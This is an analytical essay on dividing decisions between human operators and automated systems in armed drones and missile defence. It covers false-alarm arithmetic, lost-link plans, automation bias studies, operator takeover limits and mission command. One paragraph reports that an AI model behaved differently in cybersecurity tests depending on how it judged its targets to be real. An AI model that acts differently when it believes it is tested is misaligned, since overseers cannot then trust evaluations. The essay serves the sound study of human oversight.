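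Playbooks have since gone further in simulation. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) report in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies* that one operator, by calling plays, could effectively manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. This is a real gain, because one person could hardly steer 12 vehicles by hand, but a person responsible for 12 vehicles could also miss a problem with any of them.

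Most plays are responses that somebody prepared. A policy goes furthest beyond prepared responses, and Miller intends it for orders that have to cover circumstances nobody can list. Suppose a commander scores destroying the store at +10 and harming a bystander at −1,000, and the software weights each score by the probability of that outcome. At a 1% chance of harm, the attack scores 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0, the same as going home. At any higher chance, the drone should go home. Nobody has to foresee a market for this policy to apply, but the software still needs a way to estimate the chance of harm. If it mistakes the stalls for trucks, it will put that chance near zero and attack.

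### Choosing who gets which task

None of these schemes includes a rule for assigning a particular decision to a person or a machine. One criterion is predictability. Decisions that designers can specify completely, such as the lost-link routine, suit a machine. Nobody can yet write such a specification for judging whether people beside a building are loading ammunition or selling vegetables.

A lack of time can make this impossible. Fitts and colleagues cite an experiment in which pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft after they were suddenly shown their instruments. Understanding a video image and judging a target takes much longer. If an answer is needed sooner than that, only a machine can provide it, and a person has to contribute earlier, by deciding when to switch the machine on.

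The division of work also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether it could be undone. A drone that circles for ten minutes because of a stray cow only wastes some fuel, so the machine can decide to wait or leave even where a person has to approve an attack. Waiting isn't always safe, though, since the people a missile battery is protecting may die if it waits.

Finally, a remote operator can direct the machine only while the link works. If the enemy jams the radio, the machine follows its lost-link routine, even for decisions the plan gave to the operator. Planners who expect jamming should write that routine as if it were the main plan.

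### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

These criteria conflict in missile defence, where there is little time to react but shooting down a friendly aircraft is irreversible. It would help to know how many of the machine's alarms will be false. That depends on its error rate and on how many harmless objects it encounters for every real threat, which statisticians call the *base rate* problem.

During 30 days of major combat in Iraq in 2003, the US-led coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Iraq launched nine tactical ballistic missiles in the same period, according to SpaceNews, which took the figures from a Pentagon advisory panel. Suppose that an air defence system recognises all nine missiles but sometimes takes an aircraft for one:

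| Sorties misread as missiles | False alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 41,000 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | about 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

Even if a system classified 99.9% of aircraft correctly, 41 of its 50 missile alarms would be false. If the crew let it fire at everything it classified as a missile, most of its targets would be their own side's aircraft.

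The error rates are illustrative, and not every sortie passed a battery. If only a tenth of them did and all nine missiles came within range, about 4 of the 13 alarms would be false at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. In general, with *N* harmless aircraft, *M* real missiles and an error rate *e*, the share of alarms that are false is *eN* / (*eN* + *M*).

The formula also shows why the right setting can change from one war to the next, even with the same software and crew. Against 900 missiles instead of nine, the same 41 errors would be about 4% of the alarms, and automatic fire might save far more lives than it took. A commander therefore needs an estimate of what will be flying overhead before choosing a mode, and has to revisit the choice when the expected attack doesn't come.

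A second check can greatly reduce false alarms if it uses different evidence from the machine. If checking with a crew, another sensor or a list of planned flights ruled out nine in ten false alarms and never rejected a real missile, the 41 would fall to about four. An operator who looks at the same track with the same wrong label will mostly repeat the machine's mistake.

### Planned responses for an armed drone

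Planners can apply the same reasoning to the events they expect on a drone mission. The common choices are to *hold* (circle at a safe point), *return* (fly home), *continue* (carry on with the attack) or *abort* (give up the attack, whatever the aircraft does next). The table is an illustration and is not taken from any force's actual procedures. In this example, an operator has to approve each attack and a mission commander supervises the crew.

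| Event | Prepared response | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Link lost before the operator approves an attack | Hold for a set time, then return | The mission commander, before take-off; nobody once the link has gone |
| Link lost after approval, in the final seconds | Continue if the drone is still firmly tracking the approved target; otherwise abort and return | The mission commander, before take-off |
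| Satellite navigation jammed, link working | Hold, using other sensors to steer | The operator, who may continue after checking position and target on video, or order a return |
| Fuel down to the trip home plus a reserve | Return | The operator may choose a nearer landing place; only the mission commander may use the reserve |
| Target moved | Abort and hold | The operator, after finding and identifying the target again; the drone may not pick a substitute |
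| Civilians seen near the target | Abort and hold | Any crew member may order the abort; only the mission commander may allow another attempt |

Anyone in the crew can change a planned response to make the drone more cautious, but only a named person can make it less cautious. A mistaken abort usually wastes only fuel and time, and requiring a senior signature for an abort would just slow down the person who has seen the stalls.

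A planned response must not depend on whatever has failed. A drone that has lost its link can't ask the operator what to do. "Return" is nearly as useless for a drone with jammed navigation if it can find home only by satellite signals. The row for jammed navigation therefore assumes that the drone has a camera that can match the ground to a map, or motion sensors accurate enough to steer by for a while.

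Events can also happen together or cause one another. A jammer may cut the link and the navigation at once, and a drone that holds for too long after losing its link will have a fuel emergency too. Suppose a drone can fly for six hours, is two hours from home and has to land with 45 minutes of fuel left. If the link fails two and a half hours after take-off, the drone has fuel for three and a half more hours and needs two and three-quarters, so it can hold for 45 minutes at most. A fixed holding time of one hour would have been fine earlier in the flight but would now use part of the reserve. The program therefore also needs an order of priority, and in this case low fuel should override the hold.

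Prepared responses become outdated as the aircraft moves, which is why the MQ-9 crew that lost its data link on final approach had just been updating the start of its emergency mission. A holding point that is safe in the morning may be within range of an enemy battery by noon. Someone has to be assigned to make these updates, or the crew will put them off during the busiest part of the flight.

The last two rows take effect only after someone or something has noticed the event, a weakness that better drafting can't remove. The operator may see the civilians while the link is up, but when it is down, only the software can detect them. If the software has no label for people at market stalls, the row has no effect. The "target moved" row has a similar problem when a tank formation has scattered.

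### Limits of area, time and target type

Planners can reduce the damage from events missing from the table by limiting where, for how long and against what the drone may attack. The US directive on autonomous weapons takes this approach. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

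A smaller area contains fewer harmless things that the machine can misidentify as targets. Suppose its software misidentifies one in 200 civilian trucks as a missile launcher. The expected number of false targets is then 0.1 in an area with 20 trucks and 2.5 in an area with 500. Shrinking the area can therefore reduce false targets as much as a large improvement in accuracy would, and the planner can do it by redrawing the boundary on a map.

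A time limit matters because information goes out of date. If the planners who expected an empty lane beside the ammunition store allowed an attack only between 5:50 and 6:10, a drone delayed by headwinds until 7:30 would have to abort or ask again, even though nobody had thought of a market. Planners only need to end the window before their knowledge becomes doubtful, without predicting what might change.

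Limits on target type work best when the category is hard to confuse with anything civilian. A radar transmitting on a military frequency is fairly distinctive, but the category "truck" includes many civilian vehicles. Even a good category includes some objects that nobody should attack, such as an armoured vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender.

The machine should enforce these limits on the crew as well as on itself, as Fitts and colleagues proposed for airspace. If the operator clicks on a building outside the permitted area, the software should reject the order until someone with the authority changes the boundary. This will occasionally stop a good attack, but it will also stop an attack when a tired operator clicks on the wrong building.

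### Finishing an attack after jamming

Ukraine has had strong reasons to choose "continue" as the planned response to a lost link. A small attack drone often loses its signal near the end of the flight, when it drops behind trees or buildings and comes close to the jammers that protect the target. If it then holds or returns, a working jammer is enough to stop the attack.

*Terminal guidance* is the prepared response. The operator picks a target on the video, and the software stores what that part of the picture looks like. It then searches each new frame for the best match and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. The drone needs no radio link from that point. At 25 metres a second, it covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. The operator gives up control for those 20 seconds so that jamming the control link can't stop the attack. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an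 American attack drone, divided the work similarly. Just Security reports that people largely piloted them and had to give up control only for the final dive.

The drones in Operation Spiderweb could do more on their own. They could keep flying without a signal, use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets within the groups their operators had chosen, and detonate on impact without a command. Of the four stages, they could carry out all of the action, some of the analysis, and part of the decision, since that stage includes ranking targets within a group.

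Spiderweb suited this division unusually well. The targets were predictable because they were large, distinctive aircraft, often parked in the open on military airfields deep inside Russia. A mistake would probably have hit a less valuable aircraft or empty concrete. The link was likely to fail, and the drones had nowhere to return to. These conditions all favoured "continue" as the planned response to a lost link.

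Terminal guidance cannot correct a wrong choice of target. If the operator has selected an ambulance, the software will follow the ambulance through smoke and jamming. The tracker can also switch to a similar object, for example when two trucks pass each other. And the scene can change after the operator has lost the picture, such as when a family walks up to the truck in the last 20 seconds.

Planners can reduce these errors without losing the benefit. They can allow "continue" only within 20 seconds of the operator's last clear view, and make the drone abort if the match becomes poor or a second object fits almost as well. Such a drone will miss some genuine targets, and a force under heavy attack may decide that this is unacceptable.

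Russia appears to have gone further with the V2U, an attack drone it deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it could reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. Such a drone needs no control link, even at the start, so jamming its control signal can't prevent the attack. But terminal guidance carries out a choice that a person made seconds earlier, while the V2U would choose the target itself. If it mistook a civilian truck for a military one, no operator would catch the error before the attack.

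## Keeping operators able to notice trouble and take over

To stop a mistaken attack, an operator must notice the problem, understand it and act in time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation makes all three harder because it takes away the work that kept people ready to do them. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but most of her argument also applies to drone crews.

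### Bainbridge's argument

In this argument, a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much of their work as possible and leaves them the tasks that can't be automated. The designer doesn't select these tasks for how well they suit a person or fit together, and may not have thought much about what the operator needs in order to do them. In practice, the operator has to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong.

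Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and oscillate around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a computer do this may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own last correction. By the time they take over, something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

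Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge feared that later generations would lack that experience. A drone operator who has always had target-recognition software could be in the same position when the software fails and they have to search the video by eye.

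Even a skilled operator needs a current picture of the process, including what has just changed and what should happen next. In manually run plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build this picture. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer does not have that time.

Watching for trouble sounds easier, but people are bad at that as well. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for much more than half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. A classic remedy is to make operators log the readings, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in. The job that remains is boring and carries a lot of responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night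 shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. (They were at least keeping in practice.)

The operator also has to judge the computer's decisions, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task. Designers automated those decisions because the computer can make them faster than a person or weigh more factors, so the operator can't check each one as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

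That fairly describes an officer who receives 6,000 computer-generated battle plans in an hour, but it is too pessimistic about the case of the market beside the ammunition store. An operator who could never plan the drone's route as well as the software was always at least as good at recognising a vegetable stall, and can still do so.

Strauch's 2017 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which reuses Bainbridge's title, describes a cruise ship accident that closely followed much of her argument. The captain and staff captain switched on an automated navigation system with the wrong setting for the sea state, and the ship began to wander. They raised the steering limit, which silenced the alarms but allowed wider turns, and then left the bridge to the second mate. As the turns grew, he switched the system off and steered by hand, which is the usual advice. But he did not know about the settings,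 and each of his corrections made the next swing larger. The ship leaned 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured.

Accidents are a biased sample, of course. Nobody writes a report on the second mate who takes the wheel and steadies the ship.

### How much time the failure leaves

Bainbridge's practical advice depends on how quickly a failure does its damage. The last column applies it to an armed drone:

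| Time available | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | Automatic | Recovering from a stall near the ground |
| Longer, but too short for a diagnosis | A drilled action by the operator to buy time, with the machine taking any steps the operator can't fit in | Ordering "abort and hold" |
| Several minutes | The operator works out what is happening and chooses a response | Deciding whether to attack from another direction |

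If shutting down is simple and has only minor consequences, the machine should do it automatically. An aircraft can't simply stop, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it first. Bainbridge says that nobody should build a system if a failure would be too fast for people to handle, engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response, and the consequences would be unacceptable. Armed forces don't always have that option, since doing without a missile battery also carries risks.

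The middle row matters most for surprises. Bainbridge warns that drilled responses need frequent practice and a good understanding of the possible failures, but "abort and hold" is the right first move whether the surprise is a market, a school bus or a family walking up to the building. An operator can drill it without knowing which of these will appear, and can then use the minutes gained to think.

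A veto can fail even when the operator does everything right. Suppose that a drone announces its target and attacks 20 seconds later unless the operator objects. All the figures here are illustrative:

| Step | Ordinary display (seconds) | With an alarm and a clearer display (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Understand what it is | 15 | 12 |
| Decide and press the button | 8 | 8 |
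| Total | 35 | 23 |

With the ordinary display, the veto arrives 15 seconds too late. The better equipment saves 12 seconds, so the veto is still 3 seconds late. In this case the operator could only watch the attack, even though they would count as its supervisor under the crew's procedures.

Lengthening the window to 35 seconds would not solve the problem either, because if that is the typical time for a veto, roughly half of vetoes will take longer. The planner has to allow for operators at their slowest and measure the window from when the evidence appears on the screen. If the stalls come into view eight seconds after the drone announces its target, an operator with a 20-second window has only 12 seconds left.

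If there is time to wait, the planner can put the operator in the loop instead, so that a slow decision delays the attack. But this only helps if the operator uses the time. An operator under pressure to approve within 20 seconds will still not know about the market, and will have authorised the strike.

The evidence here on takeover times comes from cars. Strauch reports a simulator experiment in which a vehicle unexpectedly cut in front of the driver. Drivers of highly automated cars took considerably longer to brake than drivers in manual control, even if they had experience with the automation. In another experiment, drivers took longer to respond to a car braking suddenly ahead of them when their own car was more automated. Evidence on attention is mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that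 some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road under automation, while others did not. Drivers also face a much simpler decision than drone operators, who have to judge whether the people on the screen are civilians. A force that relies on an operator's veto should therefore measure how long its own crews take to respond, using the displays they work with.

### What people lose when the machine decides

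Laboratory experiments have tested Bainbridge's claim that people lose touch with automated work. In a 1995 experiment, participants did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. After the program failed, participants took longer to decide, and these delays were associated with poorer awareness of the situation. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. One explanation was that they had shifted from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

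A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how well that ranking matched the results. A score of +1 means that every increase in automation came with a better result, −1 that every increase came with a worse one, and 0 that there was no consistent pattern.

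| Measure | Experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tends to help when events follow the plan and hurt when they do not. The scores measure how consistent this pattern is, not how large the effects are, so a planner can't use them to calculate how many seconds a crew will lose. The results for awareness are the least consistent. Five experiments found a loss, four found no effect, and two found an improvement.

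The researchers then looked at six experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. The trade-off was much steeper, with +0.68 for ordinary performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that people stay aware of a situation by having to choose what to do. That would favour designing a drone to label buildings but leave the choice of attack to the operator. However, the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure what happened when people took over.

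*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a slightly different problem. People in that experiment recovered less well after a failure when they no longer carried out the task themselves. Leaving the decision to the operator may therefore not be enough if a machine does all the flying, and a crew that expects to take over the controls needs to keep using them.

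Jamieson and Skraaning, discussing the meta-analysis, doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should study them directly and derive design principles from the results. Most of the 18 experiments used students, which strengthens the objection. The general direction of the trade-off is still plausible because it matches accidents involving experienced professionals. The experiments give much weaker support for setting the limit at one particular stage in an air defence battery.

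### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

An operator who is awake and well informed may still trust the machine too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to report. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

Trusting a machine too little or too much can kill people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system of the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews made the opposite mistake and trusted the system when it was wrong.

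In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, use advice of this kind. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each, with some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

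An estimated 20% of people with the least background in AI changed their answer on an AI's advice, compared with 25% of those in the middle and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If they are right, giving every operator a one-hour introduction to AI could make some of them overconfident.

However, changing one's answer is not in itself automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would average 2.5, even though they had no time limit. People who do little better than chance would often be wise to defer to a well-tested adviser. The curve is therefore better evidence of who relies on the machine than of who relies on it too much.

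Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring that. In May 2025, they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. After adjusting for differences such as age, AI background and practice scores, they estimated that cadets changed to the AI's answer 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the other group.

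Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how much the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between them. Commanders would want operators to make this distinction, and the cadets' responses suggest that automation bias can change.

The cause of the habit is less clear. The cadets had received some AI training, but they had also chosen a military career and were better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. The statistical adjustment may not remove all of that difference. The public also did the experiment in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Comparing cadets before and after their AI courses would be more convincing.

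Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets ignored correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, about as often as the public (45.1%). These high rates are difficult to interpret. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and the analysis includes 516. It therefore seems to count nearly all of them, including rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

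The experiment also leaves out the kind of error in the market example. Participants always had an aircraft to identify, and whenever they could change their answer, an adviser had just drawn their attention to it. A drone that has no label for stalls gives no advice about them, so the operator has to think of them unprompted. An operator can be very good at rejecting bad advice and still fail to do this.

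### One operator, eight drones

The number of machines that one person supervises, the *span of control*, affects both the person's awareness and how quickly they can take over. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every five minutes, an operator supervising eight drones is busy for four of those five minutes and has one left for anything unexpected.

Then the enemy jams satellite navigation for all eight drones at once. The operator has to check each drone's position on its video, which takes 30 seconds per drone. The eighth drone waits 210 seconds while the operator checks the other seven. At 25 metres a second, it flies more than five kilometres in that time.

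With *N* drones that each need *t* seconds in every period of *T* seconds, the operator's routine workload is *Nt* / *T*, but the longest wait in a common emergency is (*N* − 1)*t*. Using the same illustrative figures:

| Drones | Routine workload | Longest wait if all need help at once (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 60 |
| 5 | 50% | 120 |
| 8 | 80% | 210 |
| 10 | 100% | 270 |

If no drone can safely wait for more than a minute, one operator can supervise only three, even though the workload figure gives a limit of eight. Averages are safe only when the drones get into trouble independently, but a jammer or a bad software update affects all of them at once. Thirty seconds per check is also optimistic for an emergency. If each check took 90 seconds, the last of eight drones would wait ten and a half minutes.

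Better automation can hide this problem. If prepared plays cut routine attention from 30 seconds per drone to 10, an operator of eight drones is busy only 27% of the time, and someone will propose adding more. But the plays don't shorten the queue after an event no play covers. If the planned response to jamming is to hold, waiting is less dangerous but still uses fuel.

### Remedies and what they cost

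Bainbridge proposes alarms to compensate for the limits of vigilance, with a second alarm if necessary to signal that the first has failed. A sound can reach an operator who is looking at something else. But an alarm needs a defined trigger, so it works best for planned contingencies, and too many alarms can be as bad as none. Strauch describes a pipeline that ruptured in Michigan in 2010. Alarms sounded almost immediately in a control centre hundreds of miles away, but for more than 17 hours the operators blamed a gap in the flow of oil inside the pipe. They ran the pumps twice to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out of the hole. The supervisors they called in agreed with them. False alarms also teach people to silence alarms, which contributed to a train crash in 1987 that killed 16 people.

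Machines should also fail obviously. Engineers often want a system to keep going as its condition gets worse, but Bainbridge points out that this can hide the fault until it is beyond control. On a flight from Taipei to San Francisco, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine. The autopilot held the course by steering increasingly hard against the uneven thrust. When it reached its limit, it disconnected, and the aircraft went into a steep spiral. The pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the sea. A display of how hard the autopilot was steering might have warned them earlier. A drone's tracker could similarly alert the operator when its match with the target is getting worse, though this would mean more interruptions.

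Displaying the machine's confidence could help the operator decide where to look, if that confidence matches how often the machine is right. In the aircraft experiments, the adviser's description as "extensively tested" had no connection with whether its advice was right in a given round, so cadets who trusted the description were somewhat more likely to follow its wrong advice too. A confidence figure has to be checked against results in the conditions where the crew will use it. A classifier that labels a market stall a truck with 98.7% confidence would fail that check. Even when a figure passes, the operator still needs the original video beside it.

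The operator also needs to be able to follow the machine's reasoning. Bainbridge concludes that a computer may have to make decisions using methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. An enemy may exploit that inefficiency. Checking the computer also adds work. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

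Periods of manual control maintain operators' skills. Bainbridge suggests a short period in every shift, or simulator training where this is impractical. By contrast, the airline whose Boeing 777 struck the edge of the runway at San Francisco in 2013 told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying. The pilots on that flight did not realise that the automatic throttle had stopped controlling their speed. Strauch found that crews had also failed to monitor automatically controlled airspeed in accidents at New York in 1984 and Amsterdam in 2009, so publishing the lesson had evidently not been enough to prevent further accidents.

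Manual periods make ordinary performance worse, since the machine is usually better at the task. A drone unit could reduce this effect by scheduling them on low-risk flights, for example by having operators search the video without the machine's labels on one reconnaissance flight in ten. This would also show the unit how much its operators can still spot unaided.

Keeping watches within the half-hour limit takes more people, because each new operator needs time to build up a current picture. If that takes 15 to 30 minutes and the operator can then watch a quiet screen for only half an hour, a second person must spend half to all of each watch preparing to take over. Smaller spans of control also require more people. In the jamming example, eight drones need three operators instead of one to keep every wait within a minute. That removes much of the saving in staff that made the drones attractive,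 and commanders may reasonably accept longer waits for cheap reconnaissance drones than for armed ones.

### Later verdicts on Bainbridge

Strauch, a retired investigator of transport accidents, concludes that the problems Bainbridge described remain unresolved and will stay so as long as automation is imperfect and people have to back it up. Designers have made some of these problems worse by adding functions faster than companies can train people to use them. But Strauch reports that accidents have become rarer in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. In 1983, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When Strauch wrote, the country had not had a fatal airline accident since 2013. More reliable equipment, better training and systems that warn pilots about terrain probably all helped. Automation can evidently save lives overall even if it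 weakens people's ability to take over, provided takeovers become rare enough. Armed forces can be less confident of this, because an enemy will try to make takeovers frequent.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend Bainbridge's argument from automation to training, procedures and design. They object to treating people as unreliable parts whose behaviour needs to become more uniform. Real work always differs from what designers imagined, and people make systems work by adapting to the difference. They note that designers tend to expect workers to mostly comply but become creative when necessary, yet give that creativity little formal role. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with software that could push the nose down. Neither the pilots nor the airlines knew the software existed, so the pilots of two aircraft that crashed had little chance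 of adapting to it.

Hollnagel and Dekker are right that a crew can't improvise around a machine whose workings its makers have hidden. They are less persuasive when they call human variability indispensable without saying how to tell useful variability from harmful variability. The second mate on the cruise ship was also adapting to a situation nobody had imagined, and he would have done better if he could have seen the captain's settings.

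## What people do when events leave the plan

Designers may give workers' creativity little formal role because "be creative" is hard to write into a job description. But an observer could see and time each thing a crew does when events leave the plan. When a market appears beside the ammunition store, the crew has to recognise that the plan no longer fits, make the situation safe, work out what is now happening, change the goal or the method, and give the drone new limits.

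### Five acts and what they need

| Act | Knowledge | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that the plan no longer fits | What the plan assumed, and what the lane usually looks like | Only the freedom to speak up | Seconds, if someone is watching |
| Making the situation safe | Which state is safe for this machine | Any member of the crew | Seconds |
| Forming a new account | Local habits, and how the sensors fail | Access to other people's information | Minutes |
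| Changing the goal or method | The purpose of the strike, and what other units are doing | The operator for the method, a commander for the goal | Minutes to hours |
| Giving the machine new limits | How the software will interpret them | Whoever may loosen the old ones | About a minute, with a working link |

Recognizing that events have left the plan depends on knowing the plan's assumptions. An operator whose orders mention only a building and a time may see the stalls in the lane without realizing that they matter. One who knows that the planners chose 6:00 because the lane is usually empty then will see that their reason no longer holds. David Woods (2018) adds in *Resilience is a Verb* that adapting does not always mean changing the plan. A crew that checks the lane, finds it clear and carries on has also done this part of the job, though the check will probably go unreported.

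Operators make the situation safe before they try to understand it, which is why they drill "abort and hold". A drone can circle while they work out what happened, but some machines, such as a ship under missile attack, have no safe state to enter.

When events leave the plan, people find it hard to form a new account of what is happening, because they tend to keep the first explanation that fits. Asking the machine to explain its output may not help. Ryseff (2024), in *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, reports that explanations have repeatedly made people more likely to defer to an AI without making the team more accurate. He argues that explanations only reassure people who don't know how to find the right answer, and that people who do know don't need them. This seems slightly overstated, because an explanation can also show an operator what to check. If the software reports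 that it chose "truck" because of a canvas roof, the operator can look for the roof in the video.

An operator can usually change the method, for example by approaching from another side. Abandoning the ammunition as a target changes the goal, and somebody who knows what depends on the strike has to approve that change.

The last step, setting new limits, is easy to forget. Suppose the crew decides to wait until the market closes at noon. The drone's permission to attack ended at 6:10, so the operator removes the time limit, and the drone may now attack at any hour. Checking the lane again and then setting a new window from 12:30 to 12:50 would keep the protection the old limit gave. Improvised settings can themselves be dangerous, as a workaround with Patriot launchers showed in 2003.

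### Mission command

Armies have long used *mission command* to let subordinates change the plan, and the German army developed a well-known version in the nineteenth century. In an order, the commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them choose how. The central part of the order is the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the purpose and the result the commander wants.

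If a crew is ordered to "strike the store at 6:00" and finds a market there, it can only strike or not strike. If the crew is also told that the enemy's guns must run out of ammunition before a brigade crosses the river at noon, it can propose hitting the supply trucks after they leave town. If that is impossible, the crew knows it must warn the brigade.

Mission command only works if subordinates are competent and commanders accept that they will sometimes choose badly. Woods argues that organisations need to push initiative down to the units doing the work, and that people will show less initiative if they are threatened with punishment for adaptations that look wrong in hindsight. But too much undirected initiative makes units work against each other. The drone crew might destroy the trucks that a reconnaissance team was following to a larger depot. Mission command therefore needs communication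 between neighbouring units as well as freedom from detailed orders.

### Which parts of the intent a machine can take

Some of this purpose can go into the machine, though the parts differ:

| Part of the intent | In this mission | Can the machine take it? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Destroy the ammunition | Yes |
| Limits | Attack only in a set area and at set times | Yes, if it can measure them |
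| Priorities | Sparing bystanders matters far more than hitting the store | Partly, because it also has to estimate the chance of harm |
| Purpose | Silence the guns before the river crossing | Partly, if it can reason about why the task matters |
| Acceptable risk | How much danger to the brigade justifies another attempt | It can apply a threshold that the commander sets |
| Authority to revise the purpose | Postpone the crossing | No |

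In Ryseff's view, an algorithm can learn the best way to achieve an objective, but only people will understand which objectives matter and why. This now seems to underestimate what machines can work out. A frontier model that reads the sentence about the guns and the river could probably point out that the strike is useless if the guns have already left, although the image classifier on a small drone couldn't.

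We can be less sure that a capable model would act on the commander's purpose during a mission. In cybersecurity tests, for example, Claude Mythos 5 was much better at recognising that its targets were real when it saw individual results without the history of its task. This suggests giving a separate model the commander's purpose and the latest evidence, and asking it only whether the attack still makes sense. The result may not carry over to targeting, but an air force could test this cheaply in simulation.

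Commanders also leave much of their intent unwritten. Few would write "do not bomb a vegetable market to save 20 minutes", because they expect any officer to know it. Large models have learned much of this common knowledge, so this may become less of a limit on machines. But the authority to postpone a river crossing comes from an appointment, and a machine doesn't acquire it by reasoning well.

### The capacity to stretch

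All five acts take resources that a busy crew may not have. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) defines "graceful extensibility" as the opposite of brittleness. It is a system's ability to extend its performance when a surprise pushes it past its normal limits. A system loses this ability as it approaches *saturation*, the point at which current work leaves it no capacity to respond to anything else.

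Staff planners can estimate how long a drone operator will take to deal with a surprise. If routine work takes a fraction *u* of the operator's time and the surprise needs *w* minutes of attention, the operator needs *w* / (1 − *u*) minutes to deal with it without neglecting the other drones. Suppose the surprise needs four minutes of attention. An operator who spends 30% of the time on routine work finishes in just under six minutes. One who spends 80% on it, which looks efficient when events follow the plan, needs 20 minutes.

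Woods describes three ways the capacity can fail. A system may respond too slowly and run out of resources as problems multiply. Its parts may work against each other, or it may keep using an approach that no longer suits the situation. Woods (2019) finds examples in city firefighting, where one crew's hoses can push the fire towards another crew. Firefighters also learn that by the time they are certain they need more help, it is too late to ask for it. Incident commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve.

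A drone crew also has to call for help at the first sign of trouble if a relief operator needs 15 minutes to understand the situation. Many of those calls will be unnecessary, but if the commander complains about them, the crew will soon call less often. The crew needs a voice channel free of routine traffic, and the drone needs enough spare fuel to wait while people think.

Keeping reserves costs money, and Woods accepts that the capacity to stretch trades off against efficiency. He also blames failures on brittle systems rather than erratic people, and thinks people usually keep those systems working. His evidence comes largely from case studies in hospitals, spaceflight and internet services. He argues that skilled adaptation hides how difficult it is. This is plausible, but it makes his claim about people hard to test, because nobody notices the successes that would support it. The advice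 to keep reserves doesn't depend on that claim.

### Petrov's judgement in 1983

The most famous case of a person overruling a machine is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On the night of September 26, 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received warnings from satellites watching American missile bases. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation because its military had shot down an airliner on its way to Seoul three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

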